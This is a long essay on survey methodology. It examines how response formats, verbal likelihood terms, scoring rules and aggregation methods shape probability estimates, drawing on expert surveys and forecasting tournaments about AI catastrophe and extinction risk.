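The position of the extra categories also matters. MIT's scale has four levels below a million deaths and one above. If the researchers had split the top level into three (1–10 million deaths, 10–100 million, and more than 100 million), three of the seven levels would be above a million deaths. The same expert would then give those three levels a total of 0.3 × 3/7 + 0.7 × 0.01, or 13.6%. Her reported chance of more than a million deaths would double because the researchers had described the worst outcomes in more detail.

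### Are MIT's figures too high?

Partition dependence may have influenced the MIT figures, but the study could not test this because every expert used the same five levels. The λ value of 0.3 is only an illustration, and nobody has measured λ for this panel.

If λ were 0.3 for everyone, a reported 10% would correspond to an unbiased belief of 5.7%, and only reported figures above 13% would correspond to beliefs above 10%. The estimate for false information would fall below 10%, as would the estimates for all five risks that stayed above 10% with pragmatic mitigations.

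Removing the pull toward 20% would hardly change the highest figures. The 21.5% for dangerous capabilities would rise to 22.1%, because the pull lowers any answer above 20%. A pull of the same strength for everyone therefore cannot explain why two risks are above 20%. It would also have lowered the highest severity scores, which are about 3.5, because putting 20 points on each level gives a mean of 3.00.

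The low end of the results gives more reason for suspicion. Even in the scenario with mitigations, the average estimated chance of catastrophe is at least 5% for every risk. This includes harm to AI systems themselves, although the severity scale had no column for such harm and one expert thought it more than 99.999% likely that the risk was nothing. A pull toward equal shares could produce a floor like this, since with five levels and a λ of 0.25, nobody would report less than 5%. But a few high answers could also produce it. If one expert in ten said 50% and the rest said zero, the average would be 5%.

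Another reason for suspicion is that the bias can survive where mistakes cost money. *How psychological framing affects economic market prices in the lab and field* (Sonnemann, Camerer and colleagues, 2013) reports evidence consistent with it in betting on horse races and in prediction markets for economic statistics. Other explanations might account for any one of the paper's four studies, but Sonnemann and colleagues argue that none accounts for all four.

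However, the MIT experts rated only risks they knew something about, and knowledge appears to weaken the pull. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler*, which presents a theory of how people judge probabilities, predicts a stronger pull when people know less, and reports that experiments support this. It is unclear how much the experts' knowledge reduced the pull on the MIT figures, because someone can know a lot about how AI systems fail and still have little idea how likely such systems are to kill a million people.

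The comments also show that some experts gave the five levels of harm very unequal probabilities. One gave unfair discrimination a 70% chance of substantial harm, a 30% chance of severe harm, and 0% for the other three levels. Another gave negligible harm 0% in one case because larger losses had already happened. A third gave governance failures a 40% chance of catastrophe, arguing that they lead directly to other harms such as unsafe deployment. These experts had reasons for their numbers, so it is unlikely that everyone was strongly drawn toward equal probabilities.

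Other comments sound less certain. One expert wanted to keep a "non-zero tail" for the loss of human agency, and gave catastrophe a 10% probability under business as usual and 5% with mitigations. Another noticed a shift of about five percentage points between the two scenarios and wondered how much of it came from a bias toward round numbers.

The anchors, rather than bias, could explain the high figures. An expert who thinks AI-assisted crime already costs more than $20 billion a year has good reason to put many points on "catastrophic". The changes between scenarios also show that the experts paid attention to what they were rating. With mitigations, their estimate of the chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics fell by ten percentage points, to 7%.

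Feedback between the rounds probably did little to correct any partition dependence, because the histograms the experts saw used the same five levels. Researchers could run a simple, direct test by giving half of a panel the five levels and the other half the version with three levels above a million deaths, then comparing the total chance each half gives to more than a million deaths. Without partition dependence, the two totals should be about the same.

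### The same researchers, two formats

The 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI comes closer to such a test, because it asked most respondents about the worst outcomes in two formats. One question told them to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist, then had them divide 100% among five kinds of long-run impact, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Each respondent also got one of three questions about extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and could type any percentage. Grace and colleagues report these results:

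| Outcome | Format | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad impact, such as extinction | 100% divided among five outcomes | 5% | 9.0% |
| AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | Any percentage | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within 100 years | Any percentage | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control AI causes extinction or disempowerment | Any percentage | 10% | 19.4% |

The first row has the lowest mean, though its numbers should be the highest or close to it. "Extremely bad" covers extinction and perhaps other disasters, and respondents were told to assume that the technology would exist.

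Partition dependence would explain this. An equal split gives each outcome 50% in the question about one event, which implies two outcomes, and 20% in the other question, which has five. The formula fits the means in the first two rows if λ is 0.24 and the average unbiased belief is 5.5%.

The 2022 survey is a problem for this explanation. That year the mean was 14% with five outcomes and 15.7% for the question in the second row, a gap of 1.7 percentage points. In 2023 the gap was more than seven points, and a stable bias should have produced a similar gap in both years. The 2023 medians in the first two rows are also the same, so the difference in the means must come largely from people with high estimates. Some of them may have typed 50% into the blank box because they had no idea.

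The two formats also produced different trends in researchers' concern between 2022 and 2023. The mean probability of an extremely bad impact fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents who gave it at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%. But the mean probability of AI advances causing extinction or disempowerment rose slightly, from 15.7% to 16.2%, and the median stayed at 5%.

Answers typed into a blank box can also be inconsistent. Extinction from losing control of AI cannot be more likely than extinction from AI advances in general, because the second includes the first. Yet the median was 10% for the first and 5% for the second. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves. Perhaps naming a specific cause made extinction easier to imagine.

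The survey's ordinal ratings of concern came from 1,345 respondents. Of the eleven scenarios, these five had the largest shares who answered "substantial" or "extreme":

| Scenario | Substantial or extreme concern |
|---|---|
| Spread of false information, such as deepfakes | 86% |
| Manipulation of large-scale public opinion | 79% |
| Dangerous groups making powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 73% |
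| Authoritarian rulers controlling their populations | 73% |
| Worse economic inequality | 71% |

These ratings cannot separate how likely a harm is from how bad it would be, which makes deepfakes and engineered viruses hard to compare. Deepfakes were already common in 2023, while an engineered virus could kill millions but might never appear. The 86% and the 73% could both be reasonable, but a government cannot use them to work out which threat has the higher expected damage.

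### When "unlikely" changes its meaning

Several surveys of views on AI define likelihood words with numeric ranges. This removes ambiguity within a survey, but the ranges differ between surveys. The Expert Survey asked whether users of typical leading AI systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices. The median answer was "unlikely", which meant 10–40%. In the Harvard survey from March 2026, "unlikely" meant 5–20%.

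| Probability | Expert Survey | Harvard survey |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | Below the range for "unlikely" | Unlikely |
| 15% | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| 30% | Unlikely | Possible but unlikely |

The two ranges together span 35 percentage points and share 10 of them, or 29%. If a news report said that both groups considered something "unlikely", one group could mean 7% and the other 35%.

The Harvard survey was not an expert panel. Its respondents had come to a public talk by Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They gave the probability that AI advances would cause human extinction or similar disempowerment if AI companies could carry on largely unimpeded. The analysis covers 89 people who answered both before and after the event. To calculate averages, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*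 replaced each of the seven bins with its midpoint:

| Bin | Label | Counted as |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | Very unlikely or impossible | 2.5% |
| 5–20% | Unlikely | 12.5% |
| 20–40% | Possible but unlikely | 30% |
| 40–60% | Roughly a coin flip | 50% |
| 60–80% | More likely than not | 70% |
| 80–95% | Very likely | 87.5% |
| Above 95% | Near certain | 97.5% |

Someone who thinks the chance is one in a million has to choose the same bin as someone who thinks it is 4%, and both answers count as 2.5%, which is 25,000 times too high for the first person. The bins couldn't have shown the fall in the public's median from 2% to 1 in 30 million in the 1-in-X experiment, because both values are in the lowest bin.

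The border at 5% also makes it hard to compare the audience with AI researchers, whose median on the original question was exactly 5%. On the Harvard scale, 5% falls in the "unlikely" bin and counts as 12.5%, while 4% counts as 2.5%, so a difference of one percentage point becomes ten. The audience's median before the talk was in the 40–60% bin, which is far above even 12.5%, so the border can't explain it. A much better explanation is that the audience had chosen to attend a talk about AI causing extinction.

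Bins can also distort changes of opinion. A person who moved from 41% to 59% during the evening would count as unchanged, while one who moved from 59% to 61% would count as a rise of 20 percentage points. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, but the exact size of the increase depends on treating each answer as the midpoint of its bin. The direction is more reliable, because 29 people moved to a higher bin and only six to a lower one.

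A wide bin can make opinion look more stable than it is. The Expert Survey asked how likely it is that AI will speed up technological progress more than tenfold by improving itself, and the median answer was "41–60%" in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Grace and colleagues call the results remarkably stable, but the median could have risen from 42% to 59% without leaving the bin. On a related question, respondents gave their own numbers for how likely AI is to be vastly better than humans 30 years after high-level machine intelligence arrives, and the median rose from 50% in 2016 to 60% in 2022.

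### Concern and severity in one panel

Comparing surveys doesn't isolate the effect of the format, because the people who answered also differ. The MIT study allows a closer comparison because the same experts also chose up to three risks that concerned them most.

| Rank | By mean severity | By share of experts who chose it as a top concern |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dangerous capabilities | Weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%) |
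| 2 | Competitive dynamics | Power centralization (23.5%) |
| 3 | Weapons and cyberattacks | Disinformation and influence (22.1%) |
| 4 | Power centralization | Loss of consensus reality (21.6%) |
| 5 | False information | Dangerous capabilities (21.6%) |

Three risks are in both lists, although the top three by severity have the same rounded mean and the last two by concern are tied. Farther down, the two rankings can differ much more. Overreliance, for example, ranked 8th by concern but 20th by severity.

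Asking experts to choose only three risks has its own weakness. If every expert considered overreliance the fourth most important risk, nobody would choose it and it would finish last. Saeri and colleagues considered asking experts to rank all 24 risks, but decided that this would be too demanding and that the lower rankings would mean little.

The comments suggest that the two questions also measured different things. One expert left out risks that were highly probable but likely to be mitigated soon, and chose overreliance because it develops silently and is hard to reverse. Another chose the loss of human agency partly because they expected it to be "highly neglected", which the severity scale does not measure. Both experts gave good reasons for paying more attention to a risk, and such reasons can justify a high place on the list of concerns even when the expected harm is relatively low.

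The gap may still come partly from who answered, because experts rated severity only within their own fields. The study's data are public, so other researchers could check how much this matters by counting, for each risk, how often the people who rated its severity also chose it as a top concern. If overreliance still ranked far higher by concern than by severity, the difference in who answered would not be the main explanation.

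## Which format gives more accurate judgments?

Researchers can test a response format by comparing people's answers with what actually happens, or by checking whether the answers match what people believe and predict what they do. The first test matters to a government that uses an expert survey to plan for an AI catastrophe, and the second to a campaigner who wants to know how many worried people will sign a petition. So far, numeric probabilities have mostly matched outcomes better, while verbal scales have often predicted behaviour better.

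### Rounding forecasts into words

In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff thought a planned invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs had about a 30% chance of success. They told President Kennedy it had "a fair chance", and he took this to mean the odds were good. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) recounts this misunderstanding, but examines whether numbers would still have an advantage if everyone agreed on what the words meant. Many foreign policy analysts doubt that they would, because they think world politics is too complex for anyone to tell a 60% chance from a 70% chance.

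The data came from the Good Judgment Project, which recruited volunteers for forecasting tournaments that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. The volunteers gave percentages for questions such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date. The study covers 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people on 380 questions. For each question, Friedman and colleagues did the following:

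1. They calculated a group's average Brier score from the original percentages.
2. They divided the scale from 0% to 100% into bins and replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its bin. With three equal bins, for example, everything from 67% to 100% became 83.3%.
3. They calculated the Brier score again and noted by what percentage it had risen.

The bins stood for ways intelligence reports express uncertainty. Seven bins matched the official US likelihood terms, using either the current unequal ranges or the equal ranges of another official guideline. Three bins stood for low, moderate and high confidence. Two bins stood for phrases like "we judge that", which mean only that something is more likely than not. The last four columns show the average rise in the Brier score, so a higher figure means a greater loss of accuracy.

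| Forecasters | Original Brier score | Seven official ranges | Seven equal ranges | Three bins | Two bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, working alone | 0.189 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained, working in teams | 0.136 | 0.8% | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 6.1% | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |
| Everyone | 0.153 | 0.7% | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |

Two or three categories clearly waste information. Seven cost most people very little, and the official ranges cost even the superforecasters only 6.1%.

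The superforecasters' percentage losses are large partly because their scores are so good. A superforecaster who gives 2% to something that doesn't happen scores 0.0004. With seven equal bins, her 2% becomes about 7%, which scores 0.0051. That is almost thirteen times worse, but the difference is less than 0.005. A few questions like this can raise the average loss a lot. With seven equal bins, the superforecasters' average loss was 40.4%, while their median loss was 10.2%.

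The method favors words because it assumes that every reader knows the official range and takes its midpoint, when in practice readers disagree widely about what the words mean. But everyone in the tournament answered in percentages, so the study can't show what people would have said if they had chosen words from the start. Friedman and colleagues argue that an analyst must know roughly where her judgment falls on the number line before she can pick a term. That may not be true of everyone, since the Dutch oncologists said they thought in words when they were unsure.

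### Who can make fine distinctions?

Friedman and colleagues also looked for the smallest number of equal bins that did not measurably harm a person's accuracy, which was 11.3 for the average superforecaster. In an earlier analysis with similar results, rounding superforecasters' answers even to the nearest 10% made them significantly less accurate (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019, *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*).

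Other people needed far fewer bins. The regressions in the 2018 study imply about three for an average forecaster who had no training and worked alone, and about four for one who had training and a team. These figures are probably too low, because small losses are hard to detect in people who made few forecasts. When the researchers repeated the calculation by question instead of by person, 42% of the questions needed more than seven bins. Seven bins were enough for the other 58%, though the researchers take the result as evidence against the official terms.

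The training lasted only an hour and covered topics such as base rates and common biases. Education, numerical skill and thinking style did not predict who could make fine distinctions once the researchers accounted for forecasting skill. This suggests that the analysts whom Kent called "poets" can learn to use numbers well.

Forecasts near zero matter most for AI catastrophe, and rounding them affects some groups' accuracy much more than others'. With seven equal bins, every forecast up to 14% becomes about 7%. This made superforecasters' Brier scores on such forecasts 86% worse on average, so they could evidently tell a 2% chance from a 12% chance. For forecasters as a whole, scores were only 3.4% worse on average, and the median score improved slightly. With a logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes severely, their average score improved too. Ordinary forecasters were apparently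 too quick to say that something had almost no chance, and rounding those forecasts up to 7% reduced the penalty when they were wrong.

None of this evidence covers probabilities as low as those people debate for extinction. The researchers had to change every 0% to 1% to use the logarithmic score. Forecasters also made their predictions an average of 76 days before the question closed, whereas questions about AI catastrophe often concern events decades away.

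### Gut feelings and choices

A numeric probability can match the facts but poorly predict what the person who gave it will do. Windschitl and Wells (1996), in *Measuring Psychological Uncertainty*, compared answers such as "very likely" with answers such as "80% chance" in three experiments. The verbal answers were more sensitive to changes that affect how uncertain people feel. They also better predicted which of several uncertain options people preferred and what they intended to do.

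A later set of experiments shows how verbal and numeric answers can differ. Windschitl and Wells (1998), in *The Alternative-Outcomes Effect*, asked students to imagine holding 21 of 88 raffle tickets, a 24% chance of winning. Five other people held the remaining 67, but the split among them varied. Some students rated their chance on a verbal scale from "impossible" (0) to "certain" (10). Others used a numeric scale with steps of 10 percentage points, also scored from 0 to 10.

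| Tickets held by the other five | Average verbal answer | Average numeric answer |
|---|---|---|
| 14, 13, 15, 12 and 13 | 6.1 | 3.3 |
| 52, 6, 2, 2 and 5 | 5.3 | 3.1 |

The students felt more likely to win when nobody else held more tickets than they did, although their true chance was the same. This difference was statistically significant on the verbal scale but not on the numeric one. Windschitl and Wells suggest that people compare themselves with their strongest rival when they judge by intuition, but with all their rivals together when they calculate. In another experiment in the series, the distribution of the alternatives also affected people's choices.

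The raffle shows why the two tests can favour different formats. Numeric answers were closer to the true 24% and were unaffected by a detail that should not matter. Verbal answers were less accurate, but they reflected a feeling that influences what people do. The numeric scale is therefore the better choice if only accuracy matters, though the verbal scale may be better for predicting behaviour.

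*Measuring and Conceptualizing Perceptions of Vulnerability/Likelihood* (Windschitl, 2003) proposes that people have both a belief about the objective chance of a danger and a gut feeling about it. Many people feel uneasy on a plane even though they know flying is safer than driving. An AI researcher could likewise believe extinction has a 10% chance without feeling worried enough to change jobs. If asked a single question, some people may report their belief and others their feeling. Windschitl suggests asking for both, one after the other, and explaining the difference, though he knew of no study that had tested this.

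### Tests with health risks

No format has consistently performed best in studies of health risks, according to Haase (2016), in *Measurement in Research on Perceptions of Probability and Risk*. This is partly because researchers have used different tests.

Diefenbach, Weinstein and O'Reilly (1993) asked people to rank several hazards by likelihood, then checked whether their answers on various scales put the hazards in the same order. A seven-point verbal scale did best. In a similar test by Woloshin and colleagues (2000), a line with verbal labels did best. But these tests compare a person's answers with their own ranking, not with the actual risks, so someone who overestimated every hazard by a factor of 100 could still pass.

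In 2007 Weinstein and colleagues looked at behaviour instead. They asked people how likely they were to catch flu, and a seven-point verbal scale predicted who would get vaccinated better than a 13-step percentage scale. Questions about whether people felt at risk predicted vaccination better still, which fits Windschitl's distinction.

To test accuracy, researchers need to know the right answer. Haase, Renkewitz and Betsch (2013) solved this by inventing medicines and their side effects. They showed 373 people 100 short statements about each of four medicines, one at a time, each saying whether a patient had suffered the side effect. For another four medicines, people saw a grid of 100 coloured shapes that showed the same information at a glance. They then judged the chance of each side effect in one of five formats:

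- a seven-point verbal scale
- an 11-point scale with words and numbers
- a line on which they marked a position
- a percentage
- a frequency (how many cases out of a given total)

People's judgments were generally more accurate with the two purely numeric formats, percentages and frequencies. Answers in these formats rose and fell more closely with the true probabilities and were nearer to them. The severity of the side effect made no difference. When people had to keep track of single statements, their use of the other three formats also depended on whether they had seen mostly low or moderate probabilities.

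The advantage of numbers may disappear when people have only a vague idea of the probability. In a follow-up with 87 people, Haase made the statements harder to keep track of. Percentages then followed the true probabilities no better than the seven-point verbal scale did. This is worrying for questions about AI, where people have no sequence of past cases to remember. Haase still recommends against the verbal scale for measuring probabilities, because vague impressions seem to change what people use it to express, while a percentage keeps its meaning. *Measurement Errors in Probability Judgments* is more favorable to ratings, since it found two seven-point scales just as reliable as a scale from 0 to 100. But a reliable scale only gives consistent results, which can still be inaccurate.

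Stories can affect ratings more than numeric probabilities. Betsch, Haase and colleagues (2015), in *The narrative bias revisited*, told people what share of patients had side effects from a vaccine, then showed them patients' own accounts. In the first experiment, the percentages people gave had a correlation of 0.81 with the statistic and 0.16 with the share of bad experiences in the accounts. Their ratings of the vaccine's overall risk, on a scale without numbers, correlated more with the accounts (0.44) than with the statistic (0.30).

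The overall risk rating also best predicted whether people intended to get vaccinated, with a correlation of −0.43, compared with −0.34 for a seven-point verbal probability scale and −0.22 for percentages. But "risk" covers severity as well as probability, so the rating differs from the others in more than format. Comparing the verbal scale with percentages is fairer, and their correlations were nearly equal (−0.33 and −0.31) among people who answered that format first. The case for verbal scales as predictors of behaviour therefore seems weaker than it does from the overall correlations.

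### Do numbers make analysts overconfident?

Intelligence officials commonly worry that a figure like 65% looks scientific and will make decision makers trust a guess too much. They also worry that analysts don't naturally think in numbers and will make mistakes when they have to. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested both concerns on 407 national security officials, most of them senior US military officers, and on about 3,000 people recruited online.

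Researchers randomly assigned people to answer 35 questions either in percentages or with seven official likelihood words. Most questions had known answers, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014. To score the words, they replaced each one with the average number people gave for it on that question. They then rounded the percentages to the same values, so that neither group gained from a finer scale.

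People who answered in numbers were more overconfident than those who answered in words, especially if they were bad at the task. One possible reason is that someone who feels nearly sure starts at 100% and comes down only to 95%. If she has to choose a word, she may pick "very likely", whose official range starts at 80%.

This is compatible with the rounding study, which measured how much useful information a percentage contains once someone has given it. The experiment removed that extra detail to test whether being asked for a number changes the judgment itself. A percentage can preserve more of what a good forecaster knows, but being asked for one can also lead a poor forecaster to claim more than they know. Training may help with this. Friedman (2025), in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, studied 1,894 national security officials and found that two minutes of training significantly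 improved their performance.

The 2017 study did not support the first worry, that numbers make decision makers reckless. It described fictional plans for a hostage rescue, a drone strike and aid to local forces abroad. For instance, some people read that the hostages were "likely" to be at a certain place, while others read that there was a 65% chance they were there. People rated their support for the plan, and for waiting for more information, on seven-point scales.

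Online respondents who saw numbers supported the plans 0.45 points less on average than those who saw words. In the main group of 208 officials, the average difference was 0.10 points and could easily have been due to chance. A second group of 199 officials judged one version of the hostage rescue. Their average support for the rescue was 5.33 with words and 4.52 with numbers, while their support for waiting was 3.14 with words and 4.11 with numbers.

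Numbers may have made people more cautious because the words sounded more certain. The researchers translated "likely" as 65%, but its median in Kucharski's quiz was 75%, so people who read the word may have thought the rescue had better odds. This can't easily explain the whole effect, because numbers also lowered support among online respondents in the version that gave the hostages' location as an "even chance" or 50%. The experiment shows that numbers can make people more cautious, but it doesn't show that caution was the right choice.

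Asking people for their own estimate may have less effect on what they decide. In *Investigating people's uncertainty without changing it* (Windschitl, 1996), some participants gave a numeric estimate before making a decision, a judgment or a bet, some gave a verbal one, and others gave none. Windschitl expected that giving a number would put people in a more calculating frame of mind, but five experiments did not support this.

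### Why rare events are hard to score

A forecaster's score is weak evidence of her skill when nearly everyone expects the same outcome and it happens. The choice of numeric format can also affect how well scores reflect skill. Zhu, Petrov and colleagues, in *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, asked 1,147 people to forecast quantities such as an exchange rate. In one format, people divided 100% among preset ranges. In the other, they named the value they thought the outcome had a 5% chance of falling below, then did the same for 25%, 50%, 75% and 95%.

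Asking people to name values was much better than giving them preset ranges for identifying good forecasters. The correlation between people's accuracy in the first and fifth surveys was 0.58 when they named values and 0.26 when they used preset ranges. Simulations suggested that this was partly because scores for the preset ranges were close together when the outcome was unsurprising. However, naming values confused some people, who gave them in the wrong order.

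The Brier score barely penalizes large relative errors about very rare events. Suppose the true chance of a disaster is 0.01% and a forecaster says 1%, which is a hundred times too high. Her error raises her expected Brier score by (0.01 − 0.0001)², or about 0.0001. Saying 60% when the true chance is 50% raises it by 0.01, a hundred times as much. If a tournament averages scores from both kinds of question, the first error will have little effect on the result.

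The logarithmic score penalizes errors in small probabilities more heavily. Forecasting 1% when the true probability is 0.01% worsens the score by about 0.009 on average, compared with about 0.020 for forecasting 60% when the true probability is 50%. But no scoring rule can make up for a lack of outcomes, and nobody has hundreds of independent questions about AI catastrophe. If 100 independent disasters each had a 1% chance, there would still be a 37% chance that none of them happened. About 300 such questions would have to resolve without a disaster to cast serious doubt on a forecast of 1%, and about 3,000 for a forecast of 0.1%.

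Karger and colleagues suggest that forecasters practise estimating probabilities below 1% in simulated worlds. A simulation can run thousands of times, so even a rare event would happen often enough to show which forecasters, and which formats, do best. Skill in simulations might not carry over to the real world.

### The first results from the tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 short-run questions whose outcomes were known by mid-2025. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. Both groups underestimated progress in AI and overestimated improvement in climate technology.

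The tournament did not compare words or ratings with numbers, so its results can't show which response format is best. They also don't settle the two groups' disagreement about extinction, since neither group had the better short-run record. The underestimates of AI progress are a reason to expect powerful systems sooner, but the scored questions did not test the separate judgment of how likely such systems are to kill everyone.

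The questions that resolve in 2030 won't help much in judging accuracy. The experts' median probability of extinction caused by AI by then was 200 times the superforecasters', but if humanity survives, even the experts' median will have a Brier score of only 0.00000004, where 0 is perfect.

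## How should many people's judgments be combined?

Once a survey has its answers, someone usually combines them into one figure, and the choice of rule can matter as much as the response format. Suppose five forecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 50%. Three common rules for aggregation give these results:

| Rule | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Add the probabilities and divide by five | 12.2% |
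| Median | Take the middle answer | 1% |
| Geometric mean of odds | Multiply the odds, take the fifth root and convert back to a probability | 1.0% |

An event with probability p has odds of p/(1 − p). The geometric mean of n odds is the nth root of their product:

O = (o₁ × o₂ × ... × oₙ)^(1/n)

The combined probability is then O/(1 + O). In the example, the odds are about 0.0001, 0.001, 0.0101, 0.111 and 1. The fifth root of their product is 0.0102, so the combined probability is 1.0%. Averaging the logarithms of the odds (the log odds) gives the same answer.

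One forecaster supplies 10 of the 12.2 percentage points in the mean. The median and the geometric mean of odds nearly agree only because the answers are spaced roughly evenly, most of them ten times the one before. If the highest forecaster said 99% instead of 50%, the mean would rise to 22% and the geometric mean of odds to 2.5%, while the median would stay at 1%. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), which pools forecasts from language models, also tests the harmonic mean (the number of forecasts divided by the sum of their reciprocals), which is 0.045% for these five people.

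Real surveys have the same problem. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked researchers how likely AI advances were to cause human extinction or similar disempowerment. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. A journalist could truthfully report either as the average view of the researchers surveyed.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament produced an even wider spread. In *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, Grilo (2024) analysed 163 of the tournament's forecasts of AI-caused extinction by 2100, converted them to annual risks and left out seven that were exactly 0%.

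| Measure | Annual risk of extinction caused by AI |
|---|---|
| 5th percentile | 1 in 83 million |
| Geometric mean | 1 in 18,000 |
| Median | 1 in 7,800 |
| Mean | 1 in 830 |
| 95th percentile | 1 in 170 |

The choice of rule changes the result by a factor of about 22, but the 5th and 95th percentiles differ by a factor of 489,000, so the choice of participants can matter more. Over the whole period, the median in the table comes to about 1%, between the superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI experts' 3%. The median would have been different if the organisers had recruited more of either group.

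### What each rule assumes

The mean is exactly right if one forecaster is correct, the others add nothing useful, and nobody can tell which one is correct. Each of the five forecasters then has a one-in-five chance of being correct, so the overall probability is the mean of their forecasts, 12.2%. The online essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the mean on these grounds, and also argues that decisions depend on probabilities, not on their logarithms. If the catastrophe would kill a million people, the 50% forecast alone adds 100,000 expected deaths, while raising the lowest forecast from 0.01% to 0.1% would add only 180.

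A commenter on the essay replied with an example about a lottery. Nine people put the chance of winning at 1 in 100 million, and a tenth says 1 in 10. The mean is about 1 in 100, which would make a cheap ticket an excellent investment. Another commenter gave an example with the same numbers in which the tenth person is the one to believe. Nine people put the chance of catching a virus with a certain genetic sequence at 1 in 100 million, judging only by the sequence's length. The tenth says 1 in 10, having looked the sequence up and found it in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19.

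The case for averaging log odds is that they measure the strength of evidence. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, considers forecasters who start from the same probability and then each see some evidence. Each forecaster's log odds equal the shared starting log odds plus the strength of her evidence. Averaging them gives the log odds of an imaginary forecaster whose evidence was of average strength.

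This rule also gives very low probabilities more influence than the mean does. In Neyman's example, a monster is hiding under one of three beds. One expert checks under bed 1 and another under bed 2, and neither finds it. Each gives 0.04% to the bed she checked and splits the rest equally between the other two. The mean gives bed 3 only 49.98%, although the two searches together nearly rule out the other two beds. Averaging the logarithms gives bed 3 a probability of 94.6%.

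So the rule suits AI risk if the people with very low forecasts have done something comparable to checking directly. A forecaster may give the same forecast of 0.01% because she has found a serious flaw in every argument for catastrophe or because the idea sounds absurd to her.

Averaging log odds can also produce probabilities that don't add up to 100%. Suppose exactly one of three outcomes must happen, and each of three experts gives 50% to a different outcome and 25% to each of the others. Every outcome should get a third, but *Average probabilities, not log odds* calculates that each gets 32.5%, for a total of 97.4%. An analyst can rescale the results to 100%, but then the probability of one outcome depends on whether the survey also asked about the others.

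The median needs fewer assumptions. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, note that, with an odd number of people, it is the only value that one majority considers not too high and another majority considers not too low. It depends only on the order of the answers, so it is the same whether people answer in percentages, odds or the 1-in-X format. It is also hard to manipulate. If the forecaster who believes 10% said 99% to alarm the government, the mean would rise by almost 18 percentage points and the median would not move. Its drawback is that it ignores how far away the other answers are, so it would still be 1% if the two highest forecasters were certain of catastrophe.

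Dietrich and List also show, with economic forecasts, that both the median and the mean can make a group contradict itself even when every member is consistent. The same can happen when experts split AI risk into steps:

| | Someone builds the system | Catastrophe if they do | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 80% | 5% | 4% |
| Expert 2 | 50% | 2% | 1% |
| Expert 3 | 10% | 40% | 4% |
| Median | 50% | 5% | 4% |
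| Mean | 46.7% | 15.7% | 3% |

Each expert has multiplied correctly, but the medians of the two steps multiply to 2.5%, while the median of the experts' own products is 4%. Similarly, the means of the two steps multiply to 7.3%, while the mean of the products is 3%. An analyst can avoid this mismatch by multiplying each expert's answers before combining them, but only if the same people answered both questions.

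### What one answer of 0% does

If the most sceptical of the five forecasters says 0% instead of 0.01%, the mean and the median hardly change, but the geometric mean of odds falls to zero because one of the odds being multiplied is zero. A single answer of 100% would raise it to 100%. If one forecaster says 0% and another says 100%, it is undefined.

| Lowest answer | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
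|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 12.2% | 1% | 1.0% |
| One in a million | 12.2% | 1% | 0.4% |
| One in a trillion | 12.2% | 1% | 0.03% |
| 0% | 12.2% | 1% | 0% |
| Left out | 15.3% | 5.5% | 3.2% |

Analysts who want the geometric mean therefore have to replace the zeros or drop them. To replace them, they have to make up a number, and the table shows how much the result depends on whether they choose a millionth or a trillionth. Dropping the zeros excludes the most sceptical people and raises the result.

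Grilo dropped the tournament's seven forecasts of zero, six of them from superforecasters, arguing that nobody can be infinitely confident that humanity will survive. That is a reasonable objection to the number, but Grilo also supposes that these people meant "astronomically low", and dropping their answers loses the information that they were sceptical. The median can include these answers, because their exact values don't affect it as long as they are below the middle.

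### Extremizing

All three rules produce a figure between the lowest and highest forecasts, but sometimes the right answer is outside that range. Neyman imagines a coin whose chance of landing heads could be anything from 0% to 100%, with every value equally likely. Two experts each see one flip land heads, so each correctly puts the chance of heads on the next flip at two-thirds. The right combined answer is also two-thirds if they saw the same flip, but it is three-quarters if they saw different flips, because two heads are stronger evidence than one.

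Extremizing is meant to correct for this by pushing the combined forecast away from 50%. A common method is to raise the combined odds to a power above 1. With a power of 2, odds of 1/9 (a 10% chance) become 1/81 (1.2%).

Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014) add random error as a reason in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*. Someone whose considered estimate is 1% can mistakenly go at most one percentage point too low, but can easily go 20 points too high. Such errors pull the mean, but not the median, towards 50%.

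For rare events, though, the average forecast should usually be pushed away from the base rate rather than from 50%. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (Satopää and Ungar, 2015) gives the example of a region where it rains on 20% of days and the average forecast for tomorrow is 30%. The usual method would push that forecast away from 50%, towards zero. But the forecasters evidently have some reason to think rain is more likely than normal, and if their reasons differ, the combined forecast should be above 30%.

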